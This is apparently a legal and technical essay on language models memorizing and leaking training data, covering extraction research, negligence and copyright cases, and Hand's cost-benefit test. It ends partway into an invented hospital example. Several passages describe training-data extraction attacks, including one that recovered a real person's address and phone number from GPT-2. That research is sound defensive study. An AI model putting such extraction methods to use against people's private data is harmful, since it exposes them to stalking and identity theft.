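# What Reasonable Care Against Training-Data Memorization and Leakage Would Require

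## Memorization, leakage and the idea of reasonable care

A large language model answers questions and drafts documents by predicting what text comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, including web pages, books, code and sometimes private records. Most of its output is new, but occasionally a model has stored a passage of its training data and reproduces it almost word for word. The passage may contain a stranger's home address or a page of a novel. Specialists call this storage *memorization*. *Leakage* occurs when the stored text reaches someone who should not have it.

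In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled on a suit over song lyrics that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Very simple prompts, asking for the words of a named song or for its refrain, were enough to make OpenAI's system produce the lyrics, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed about whether this was copying. The court thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that both their presence in the model and their delivery to a user count as reproduction under copyright law, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*. The case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich,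 according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

### How prediction comes to store text

A model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one. At every position in the training text it gives each possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make it up, so as to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, define the quantity that training minimizes, the loss. For a document of $n$ tokens it comes to

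$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{p_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the token at position $t$, given all the tokens before it. The loss falls to zero only when every actual next token has probability 1, meaning the model has memorized the document. Learning English and storing one particular paragraph can both lower the loss, and nothing in the formula separates the two.

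Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorized some of its training text, even though on average it scored only about 10% better on that text than on fresh text. For some years, researchers had taken small average gaps like this as a sign that a model had learned general patterns and memorized little.

A model is likely to reproduce a long passage only if it gives nearly every correct next token a very high probability, because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each correct token has a probability of 0.5, the model will produce a given run of 50 tokens about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.99, about 60% of the time. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, compare a memorized passage to a loaded die that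 lands on the same face 95% of the time.

Lemley and Cooper's experiments show that models memorize some books far more than others. When given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, a 99.2% match. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Meta's training data, produced plausible prose but nothing close to the book. Nobody can locate a book by inspecting the model's weights, and according to Lemley and Cooper, even the people who build models typically cannot tell which pieces of information a model has kept. A developer who wants to know what its model has memorized therefore has to test it.

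### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Lawyers and engineers have often used these words interchangeably. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish them for a legal audience. *Extraction* happens when a user deliberately gets a model to output an exact or near-exact copy of a piece of training data by prompting it. *Regurgitation* happens when a model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it, so every extraction is also a regurgitation. (Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for the unintended cases.) *Memorization* is the broadest term. A model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by prompting or by any other means.

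Resemblance alone does not count as memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of AI-generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognizable, which may raise a copyright problem, but no training image showed such a scene.

Under these definitions, memorization happens in the model during training, while the other two happen in the model's output, perhaps years later or never. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw a comparison with Google Books. Google holds complete scans of the books but permanently withholds some snippets and whole pages from searchers. Similarly, a model can hold a phone number that no user ever receives.

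The point became contentious after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, showing long passages from its articles that GPT-4 had reproduced with small changes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts, and that this was "not typical or allowed user activity". Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that no prompt could extract the articles unless they were already in the model. They add that developers choose which data to train on and how, and then which prompts to refuse or which outputs to check before a user receives them. They are right about where the copying happens, but OpenAI's reply still bears on whether a developer was careless, because how hard a text is to extract affects how likely its presence in the model is to harm anyone.

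### The 50-token test

Researchers can't read memorized text from a model's weights, so they measure memorization mostly by trying to extract it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a model passages from its training data with the last 50 tokens removed. The model continued each passage by always choosing the most probable next token, and an extraction counted as a success only if it reproduced the missing 50 tokens exactly. The test now commonly uses 100-token passages, half as prompt and half as target, as in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in the 2022 data. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) estimates that 50 tokens is roughly 37 words and calls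 that length the field's minimum, though researchers still dispute how long a match must be.

A match between a model's output and its training data proves memorization only if the model could not have produced the text otherwise. Cooper's simplest example is a user asking a chatbot to repeat the first line of *Harry Potter* after them. The chatbot will do so, which shows that it follows instructions. Less obviously, a model can also complete predictable text without having memorized it. To account for this, Carlini, Lee and colleagues also ran their passages through GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them.

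Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned that check into a rule. A model's output is evidence of memorization only if the model gives the passage a higher probability than it gives comparable text from outside its training data. With targets of only ten tokens, they estimate that about 24% of apparent extractions of Wikipedia text from one open model were false positives. Failing to extract a passage, however, is only weak evidence that the model has not memorized it. For Llama 3.1 70B and certain books, the probability needed to establish memorization was as low as $10^{-27}$, so a model can have demonstrably memorized a passage that has no practical chance of appearing in an answer.

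The 50-token test also assumes that the tester already holds the text. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, uses the usual names: memorization is *discoverable* if the passage comes back when someone supplies its opening, and *extractable* if an outsider can get it without knowing the training data. (The literature is not consistent here. Carlini, Lee and colleagues call a passage "extractable" when it passes their own test, which relies on the training data throughout.)

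Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in their 2020 attack on GPT-2 that an outsider could extract training text without access to the training set. They generated a large amount of text from the model and looked for samples to which GPT-2 assigned a far higher probability than a separate reference model did. Of the 1,800 candidates they selected, more than 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a real person's full name, physical address, email address, phone number and fax number.

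The count of 600 is a minimum, not a rate. Carlini (2025) explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that the team checked every candidate by hand and stopped at 1,800.

An author who sues can prompt the model with the book's opening, but strangers who might extract a phone number seldom have the 50 tokens that came before it on some old web page. The discoverable share therefore probably overstates what strangers will obtain, while the share an outsider's attack extracts understates what the model contains. The two measures are also less distinct than their definitions suggest, since in the Munich case a song title was a sufficient prompt, and a person's name might be too. Carlini, Lee and colleagues concluded that a proper audit probably has to prompt the model with its own training data, because no other known method finds the less accessible passages.

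### Output that only looks memorized

Verbatim text can also come from retrieval, in which the system fetches a document when the user asks a question and places it in the model's prompt. The model then copies from the prompt, and its weights need not contain the passage. The complaint that CNN filed against the AI search company Perplexity in May 2026, cited by Rijo, describes a browser assistant reproducing text from a paywalled article while the demand for a subscription was still on the screen. The user cannot tell whether text was retrieved or memorized, but the difference matters a great deal to the developer, because retrieval is a problem with the index and the product, while memorization is a problem with the training data and the model.

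When a chatbot gives out a wrong phone number, it can be hard to tell whether memorized training data is the cause. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono*, describes Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from people looking for an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop or a cosmetic treatment. Where he could confirm the source, it was mostly Google's Gemini Flash; in one case ChatGPT had given his number as a restaurant's. Gizmodo (2026), summarizing reporting by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a software developer in Israel with the same problem and notes that the assumed explanation is personal data in the training set. That may be right, but a model can also retrieve a page that lists the wrong number, or generate plausible digits that happen to belong to somebody. The wrong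 answer looks the same in all three cases, and care with the training data would not prevent the last two.

### What makes memorization more likely

The best-known measurements of what drives memorization are now dated. Carlini, Lee and colleagues made them in 2022 on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on the same 825-gigabyte public dataset.

Models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the probability rose steeply for strings that occurred hundreds of times. The Munich court also linked repetition to memorization, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary that lists recurring content among the possible causes. Repetition isn't necessary, however, since the personal details that GPT-2 reproduced each appeared in a single document.

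Larger models also memorize more. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share of passages the model could reproduce by 19 percentage points. The GPT-2 control models showed no such growth, so better guessing does not explain the increase. The 2020 study had already found larger models more vulnerable.

The remaining factor is prompt length. Unlike the others, it doesn't change what the weights store, but a longer prompt draws out more of it. The largest model reproduced 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

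These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text, so they show trends but are little use for estimating totals. The researchers estimate that the largest model memorized at least 1% of the whole dataset. Later estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, and Lemley and Cooper warn that each depends on the model, data and method used. Carlini adds that larger models memorize more when developers train them the same way as smaller ones, but that developers don't have to keep doing so.

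A developer can remove duplicates from the data before training, which lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. Using a smaller model is a harder precaution to accept, because much of a model's usefulness comes from its size. A company that runs its model as a service can cap the length of prompts, as Carlini, Lee and colleagues suggested, but a company that publishes the weights cannot.

### Negligence and strict liability

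Negligence is the part of American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. It is mostly made by judges and varies by state. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out its elements, and the injured person must prove that each is more likely than not true. That person could be a woman whose private number a chatbot gave to a stranger, who then harassed her.

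- **Duty.** The developer owed her some care in the first place. Courts now usually presume a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others.
- **Breach.** The developer fell short of reasonable care.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for that failure, and the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. If the chatbot found the number on a live web page, a complaint about training data fails here.
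- **Harm.** She suffered an injury that the law recognizes. Risky conduct that hurts nobody gives no claim.

Reasonable care is the care that a reasonably prudent person in the developer's position would have taken. Lawyers call this level of caution the *standard of care*. The standard is objective. Choi writes that it would be the same for an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert, and that ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse. Following industry practice is not enough if the whole industry lags, but the law does not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that few have put into practice. A developer training a model in 2026 could therefore hardly claim not to know that repetition in the training data is a cause of memorization, since this has been in the published literature for years.

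Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm it caused even if it took every due precaution (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add others. Liability for defective products is also sometimes called strict, but in practice it mixes strict rules with tests much like negligence, and whether an AI system counts as a product is unsettled.

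A developer that removed every duplicate, tested for months and still leaked the woman's number would have to pay damages under strict liability but would probably win under negligence. Choi gives the usual argument for strict liability, that it pushes whoever knows most about reducing a danger to use that knowledge or pay for the harm. He also gives the reply that if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalizes them. Each argument partly fits memorization, because its main causes are publicly known but no developer can list everything its model has stored.

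A negligence case over the woman's phone number would mostly be about breach. Her lawyers would have to name steps the developer could have taken but did not, in training, in testing or in the product around the model. The court would then decide which of those steps a reasonable developer would have taken, given what people in the field knew when the company trained and released the model. An auditor can ask the same question before any harm occurs.

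## Who is owed a duty, and for what harm

A court considers a developer's precautions only if the developer owed this plaintiff a duty of care and negligence law compensates the kind of injury she suffered. Both conditions are usually clearly met after a car crash, because the presumption of a general duty developed around bodily injury and property damage. Memorized text usually causes financial loss, fear, embarrassment, or a lost sale for an author, rather than physical injury. For such harms, American courts look closely at who the plaintiff is and how she is connected to the defendant.

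The people most likely to sue are strangers whose details the developer scraped from the web, patients or employees whose records went into fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized dataset), the developer's own users, and authors. Authors and programmers have already brought negligence claims, and judges have dismissed them. For the other groups, the closest rulings involve data brokers, employers and a careless government office.

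### Strangers whose details came from the web

A woman whose private number a chatbot gave to a stranger has her best case if the stranger attacks her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an online data broker had sold a young woman's Social Security number and workplace address to a man who then went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that the broker owed her reasonable care, even though she had never dealt with it, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results of selling such details. A chatbot's developer can reply that it never knowingly sold anyone's details, but that reply is weaker once its own tests have shown the model giving out home addresses.

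If the stranger only pesters her, her claim is much weaker. Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that American law usually imposes no duty to take care against causing emotional distress, even severe distress, outside a few narrow situations, such as seeing a close relative die through someone's carelessness. Being the defendant's customer rarely changes this. In a 2011 New Jersey case he cites, vegetarians who had eaten meat-filled food from a restaurant could not recover for their distress.

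Financial loss is also hard to recover. Under the *economic loss rule*, negligence law does not compensate a plaintiff for lost money unless she also suffered an injury to her body or property, or has some special relationship with the defendant. Ramakrishnan gives the example of *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money by relying on a carelessly prepared audit report, and New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence. So if the woman changes her number and loses clients over it, she will probably bear the cost herself.

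Three class actions over scraping produced no ruling on whether a developer owes a duty to the people in its training data. The plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Google in 2023, alleging negligence, among other claims, for training on what people had posted online. The plaintiffs in *P.M. v. OpenAI* withdrew their suit that September. In May 2024 a federal judge dismissed a very similar complaint, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, because its length and policy arguments made the legal claims almost impossible to assess. The suit against Google continued as a copyright case.

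Programmers suing over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, alleged that their personal data had been misused. In May 2023 the court found that this allegation showed no privacy injury and dismissed the negligence claim that rested on it, according to the law firm Skadden (2023).

### Patients, employees and users

Plaintiffs do better when the defendant collected the data from them directly. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen the Social Security numbers, bank details and other records of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, and used some of them to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had neither encrypted the data nor kept adequate firewalls. Two lower courts rejected the claim, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived it. The court reasoned that UPMC owed its employees reasonable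 care because it had created the risk itself, by requiring them to hand over the information as a condition of employment and then storing it on computers that outsiders could reach through the internet. The thieves' crime did not excuse UPMC, because theft is a foreseeable result of careless storage.

The court also held that Pennsylvania's economic loss rule blocks a negligence claim that merely restates a breach of contract, but does not block a claim for breach of a duty that exists apart from any contract, even if the only loss is money.

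Georgia's highest court went the other way a year later in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), holding that the state's common law imposes no general duty to safeguard personal information. An employee of the state's Department of Labor had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet containing the names, phone numbers and Social Security numbers of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. These facts are closer to a model's leak than the theft at UPMC is, since no thief was involved and the recipients had not gone looking for the data. A plaintiff's chances therefore depend a good deal on the state.

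A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on patient records and then opens it to the public is in much the same position as UPMC. The hospital collected the records from people who had little choice about giving them, and it chose to put them into a system known to reproduce its training data. The patients' claim may even be stronger than that of UPMC's employees, because the records can leak without anyone breaking in. The patients have a much weaker claim against the company that supplied the original model, because that company never dealt with them and may never have seen the records.

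HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, has a similar limit. Stout (2026) explains in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a paper for the International Center for Law and Economics, a US policy research center, that the law covers health-care providers, health plans, clearinghouses and the businesses that handle data for them. It does not cover a developer that trains a general model on web text, even if some of that text concerns people's health.

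Users are an intermediate case because they give a chatbot company their text directly but also accept its terms of service. The employees gave UPMC their information directly too, so a court that followed *Dittman* would probably find that the company has a duty to protect users' text. But in states with a stricter economic loss rule, the company can argue that a customer who has lost only money should sue under the contract, in which the company set limits on its own liability.

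### A leak that nobody has misused

In federal court a plaintiff must also have *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent. In the leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages only to the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to a business. It compared the rest to the subject of a defamatory letter that the writer never takes out of a desk drawer. By the same reasoning, a phone number that a model has memorized but never produced gives its owner no claim for damages in federal court.

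Courts disagree about whether people can sue when their data has leaked but nobody has misused it. In *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021), an employer had mistakenly emailed the Social Security numbers of about 130 workers to its whole staff. The federal appeals court in New York found no standing to sue, because nobody had targeted or misused the data. Two years later, in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan*, the same court held that a hacker's access to a former employee's Social Security number was itself a concrete injury, much like the publication of private facts. A chatbot leak resembles both cases. The recipient may have found the number by accident, as in *McMorris*, but anyone else can ask the chatbot the same question.

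In January 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled, in its *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), that three of the five programmers suing over Copilot had standing to seek damages because they had examples of Copilot reproducing their own code. The other two had no such examples and could seek only an injunction, on the ground that Copilot was substantially likely to reproduce their code in future. GitHub and OpenAI objected that the three had manufactured their injury by entering their own code as prompts. Judge Jon Tigar answered that people can willingly bring an injury on themselves and still have standing.

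That answer helps programmers more than it would help the woman with the phone number. The programmers complained that Copilot output licensed code without its license, and it didn't matter to that complaint who typed the prompt. But if the woman asks a chatbot for her own number and gets it, nobody has learned anything new about her. She can show that the model holds the number, but to recover damages she probably has to show that a stranger received it. State courts have their own rules on who may sue, and some are looser, so a plaintiff whose data leaked but wasn't misused may prefer to start there, as the UPMC employees did.

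### The argument over a wider duty

Ramakrishnan calls these gaps in the law "remedial black holes" and wants courts to fill them. He proposes that developers owe a duty to take care not to release models that behave in ways that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did the same. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss because he thinks it would reach too far and might, for instance, make a developer liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had grown fond of.

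He gives several reasons. Leading developers have promised governments to guard against such behavior, and the public has some right to hold them to it. Courts have created new torts before, such as invasion of privacy, when existing ones lagged behind what most people thought right. And a developer has a closer tie to its model's conduct than an employer has to an employee's, since the developer made the model. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had cheated them, even though their loss was purely financial, because the bank knew or should have known that he was a risk.

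His closest example to memorization is a model that learns intimate facts about someone in confidence and then publishes them. As he describes current law, the tort of publicly disclosing private facts requires at least recklessness, so a victim of ordinary carelessness has no claim. He concedes that a negligence duty here would be expensive for developers and would require courts to make law aggressively, but he finds the case for it compelling.

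Stout would keep liability narrower. He argues that a model's weights encode probabilities about language, not records that anyone can look up, and that American privacy statutes regulate particular acts by particular kinds of business, usually the disclosure or misuse of identifiable information. He therefore sees no basis for treating the weights as a store of personal data. He warns that rules written for databases would discourage useful technology to prevent a marginal harm.

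Stout's evidence that the harm is marginal is mixed. He cites tests in which recent large models completed about 1–4% of sampled training passages verbatim, a low rate. He also cites a rate of 0.1% for GPT-2, but he divides by all 600,000 samples that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated, most of which they never checked. Stout adds that models are unlikely to repeat a private person's details unless the web repeats them too. GPT-2 repeated such details when each appeared in only one document, although developers have cleaned their data more thoroughly since.

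Stout and Ramakrishnan disagree less than their titles suggest. Stout objects to liability for what a model contains, whereas Ramakrishnan's duty concerns what a model does, so a court could accept both positions. They do disagree about how much a developer should pay once the information comes out. The rarity of leaks affects how much precaution the duty requires, but has little to do with whether a duty exists.

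Even the wider duty might not cover the woman with the phone number. The privacy tort that Ramakrishnan borrows from protects only private facts, and it generally requires the defendant to spread them widely. A number that already appears on an old web page, and that a chatbot gives to one man, may fail both requirements. A patient whose diagnosis emerges from a fine-tuned model would have a far better claim.

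### Authors and programmers

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the writers Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman, Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey alleged that OpenAI had been negligent in collecting their books and running systems trained on them. In February 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the negligence claim before any evidence came in, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the Motions to Dismiss* (2024). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín found that the writers had identified no duty to safeguard the "public information" in published books, and that possessing someone's books did not create a special relationship with the author. The precedent the writers relied on, *Witriol v. LexisNexis* (2006), involved a company that was the custodian of people's personal and confidential information. In a footnote, the judge added that the economic loss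 rule might also bar the claim.

She gave the authors leave to amend their complaint, but the new version dropped negligence. Her distinction favors patients and employees, whose records are confidential and in someone's custody. It weakens the claims of people whose details a developer found on the open web, because those details are as public as the books.

The Copilot programmers lost their negligence claim for a different reason, *preemption*, which means that the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims covering the same ground. A state claim is preempted if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to one of the author's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. It survives if it has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In January 2024, Judge Tigar held that the programmers' claims,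 including negligence, were preempted because they were mainly about "the unauthorized reproduction of their code", as Courthouse News quotes him.

Carelessness does not count as an extra element because it describes how the defendant came to copy, and the right that the programmers wanted to enforce was still the right to control copying. Privacy plaintiffs have less to fear from preemption. A phone number is a fact, which copyright does not protect. Copyright does protect a private email, but someone who sues because strangers have read it is complaining of exposure, and copyright law has no equivalent right against exposure.

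The programmers' other claims have lasted longer than their negligence claim. In mid-2024 Judge Tigar dismissed their claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids stripping authorship and license information from copies, but let their claims for breach of open-source licenses proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, GitHub Beat Digital Copyright Claims From Programmers* (2024). The federal appeals court in San Francisco heard their appeal in February 2026. According to the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the only question on appeal is whether the Act applies only to identical copies, so negligence is no longer in dispute there.

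### Why copyright needs no carelessness

Copyright owners usually don't need to prove negligence. To prove direct infringement, an author must show that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of her work. A developer that took every known precaution and still copied has therefore infringed. Fault mainly affects the damages. Statutory damages in the United States normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful and as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Intent matters more for a company that only provides a service others use to infringe. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court required proof of intent, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026).

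The defendant can still argue fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* (both 2025), federal judges in California held that training on books was fair use, and both noted measures that kept copied text from reaching users. Neither judge decided whether a trained model is itself a copy of the books it has memorized.

The Munich Regional Court did decide that question for nine song lyrics in GEMA's suit against OpenAI. It granted most of what GEMA asked for, including an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). It rejected a separate claim that wrongly attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights. German law allows an injunction without proof of fault, but damages require at least negligence. The court accepted that training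 data is hard to remove from a finished model but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement, as Conventus Law reports. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), which notes that the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice.

On July 31, 2026, the same Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose software generates music, over six songs. It again held that memorization in the model is reproduction, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail and still counts as a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The English High Court had reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a case about an image generator with different evidence.

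Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to land somewhere in between, depending on how easily someone can extract a work from the model. Under the Copyright Act, an object is a copy only if the work is "fixed" in it stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but nobody would say it contains the play, because the user has to type in the whole text. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, can take 50 tokens from any point in the first *Harry Potter* book and produce the next 50 word for word with a probability above 95%. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy of that book in the model, but not of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which thousands of attempts have failed to extract.

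The difficult cases are works that emerge once in a thousand tries. Lemley and Cooper lean toward saying that the model holds no copy of these, since the other 999 answers were plainly not stored in it. But they point out that a passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance can still be far more probable than any alternative, in which case a search for the model's most probable continuation will return it every time. So whether a work is easy to extract depends partly on the method, and a work that looks hard to extract today may look like a copy when someone finds a better method.

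Their account is a prediction, and they call the result unsatisfying as policy. A model that contains a copy infringes on its face even if nobody ever extracts the work. Each download of a model with open weights would make another copy, which exposes developers who publish their models to more damages than those who keep them on their own servers. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients when the article appeared.)

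Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that extraction cannot show a copy inside the model, because it depends so much on the prompt and on what the tester already knows. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the image appears only after a second system has interpreted the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no second system, because the model under test generates the text itself, and that careful tests rule out the prompt as the source. Their reply is a good answer on whether the model has memorized the text, but it does not settle whether the law should call the result a copy. Lemley and Cooper themselves say it should not for the weakly memorized works.

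Under their test, a developer's precautions can also affect a kind of liability that formally ignores them. Courts excuse trivial copying, and they consider how visible a copy is when deciding whether it is trivial. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a memorized book might count as trivial if a chatbot's safeguards make it impractical to extract. No court has yet applied the doctrine this way, and a 2025 study they cite, which reviewed the case law, found that the triviality defense usually fails.

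## How a court weighs a precaution against the risk

American judges usually decide whether reasonable care required a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it would probably have prevented. A developer that owes someone reasonable care therefore does not have to take every step that might protect that person. The best-known version of this comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a ruling about a sunken barge by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

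### The barge and the formula

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, lay at a crowded Manhattan pier with other barges tied to her. Two men from a tug adjusted her ropes badly, and six barges drifted away together. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but the bargee who looked after her had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody knew she was leaking and she sank.

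Her owner claimed its loss from the companies responsible for the tug, which replied that the owner had been careless too. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

Hand put no numbers into this formula. He weighed the short January days and the wartime harbor, where tugs were constantly moving barges, against a bargee's need to go ashore sometimes. He concluded that in these conditions the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and he left nights undecided. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

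Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, states much the same test. Its main factors are the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm and the burden of precautions. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, points out how much the word "foreseeable" matters. A court should use the estimates a reasonable person would have made beforehand, not estimates made in hindsight. Reasonable care also sometimes includes finding out how likely the harm is, so a hospital that releases a model without testing it cannot rely on its ignorance of what the model has memorized.

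Jurors in ordinary negligence trials never see the formula. (The barge case was a shipping case, which judges decide without a jury.) *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady 2019) explains that judges tell jurors to consider what a reasonable person would have done. Jurors may forgive a lapse that plainly fails the formula, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. Judges use the comparison of costs and benefits to overturn verdicts that demand a precaution costing more than it is worth. A developer can therefore learn more from the formula about what a court will not demand than about how a jury will react when a cheap precaution is missing.

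### The plaintiff has to name the precaution

To apply the formula, the plaintiff has to identify a specific step that the defendant did not take, called the *untaken precaution*, and show that it would have prevented her injury and was worth its cost. Guttel (2007), in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, adds that under the conventional test the defendant is careless only if nobody else could have prevented the harm more efficiently. That condition rarely helps a developer, because people whose details are in the training data usually don't know it and can do nothing about it.

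In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), which Grady describes, the plaintiff failed at this stage. A power line fell onto a telephone wire in a storm, and the noise injured a woman who was on the phone. She argued that the power company should have insulated its line or hung a wire-mesh basket under it. The New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected both ideas because either would have kept a fallen line live and could have electrocuted people in the street. The court added that a better precaution might exist, but that she had to find it and prove it.

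Data-security plaintiffs have failed in a similar way. The *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), from the Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, cites *Silverpop v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), in which a federal appeals court rejected a negligence claim over a data breach because the plaintiff had offered no evidence of the industry's usual precautions.

A patient cannot show that a hospital was careless just by showing that its model disclosed her diagnosis. She has to argue that the hospital should have taken a specific precaution, such as removing repeated notes before training, and that this precaution would have prevented the leak. Removing duplicates would do little to protect a diagnosis that appeared in only one note.

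### Added cost against added safety

A barge either has a bargee aboard or it does not. Most developers have taken some precautions, and the dispute is about whether they should have taken one more. The Sedona Conference rewrote Hand's formula for this situation, to cover organizations that hold personal information:

$$B_2 - B_1 < (P \times H)_1 - (P \times H)_2$$

An organization's security was unreasonable if B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂, where B is the burden, P the probability of harm and H its magnitude. The subscript 1 marks the safeguards the organization had, and 2 marks those safeguards with the proposed change. The test is met if the change would have added less burden than it removed in expected harm. Grady's *Causation and Foreseeability* applies the same reasoning to a driver passing a school, who should keep adding care until the burden of more care would exceed the risk it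 removes.

A court counts effects on people outside the lawsuit when it weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk it would reduce. A patient suing over one leaked diagnosis can therefore point to the harm that the precaution would have spared every other patient. The burden includes any loss in the model's usefulness, whether the hospital or its patients bear it.

Under the Sedona test, a court considers what the organization knew, or could reasonably have known, when it allegedly failed to take reasonable care. In a breach case, that is normally the time of the breach. The date matters a great deal for a language model because some precautions work only during training. Adding one two years after release would mean retraining the model at much greater cost, so a plaintiff will often want the court to apply the test as of the day training began.

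The test is a proposal that no court has to follow, but judges have read similar weighing into existing law. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Federal Trade Commission accused a hotel company of unfairly poor data security, and the company replied that the law gave it no fair notice of what counted as adequate. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the statute gave companies notice to expect a cost-benefit analysis, covering the probability and size of the harm to consumers and the costs to consumers of stronger security.

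### An invented example: the hospital's model

All the figures in this example are invented. A hospital fine-tunes a model on the notes of 10,000 patients and lets the public use it. A leak would cost the patients $5 million, or $500 each, and the chance of a leak without special precautions is 10%.

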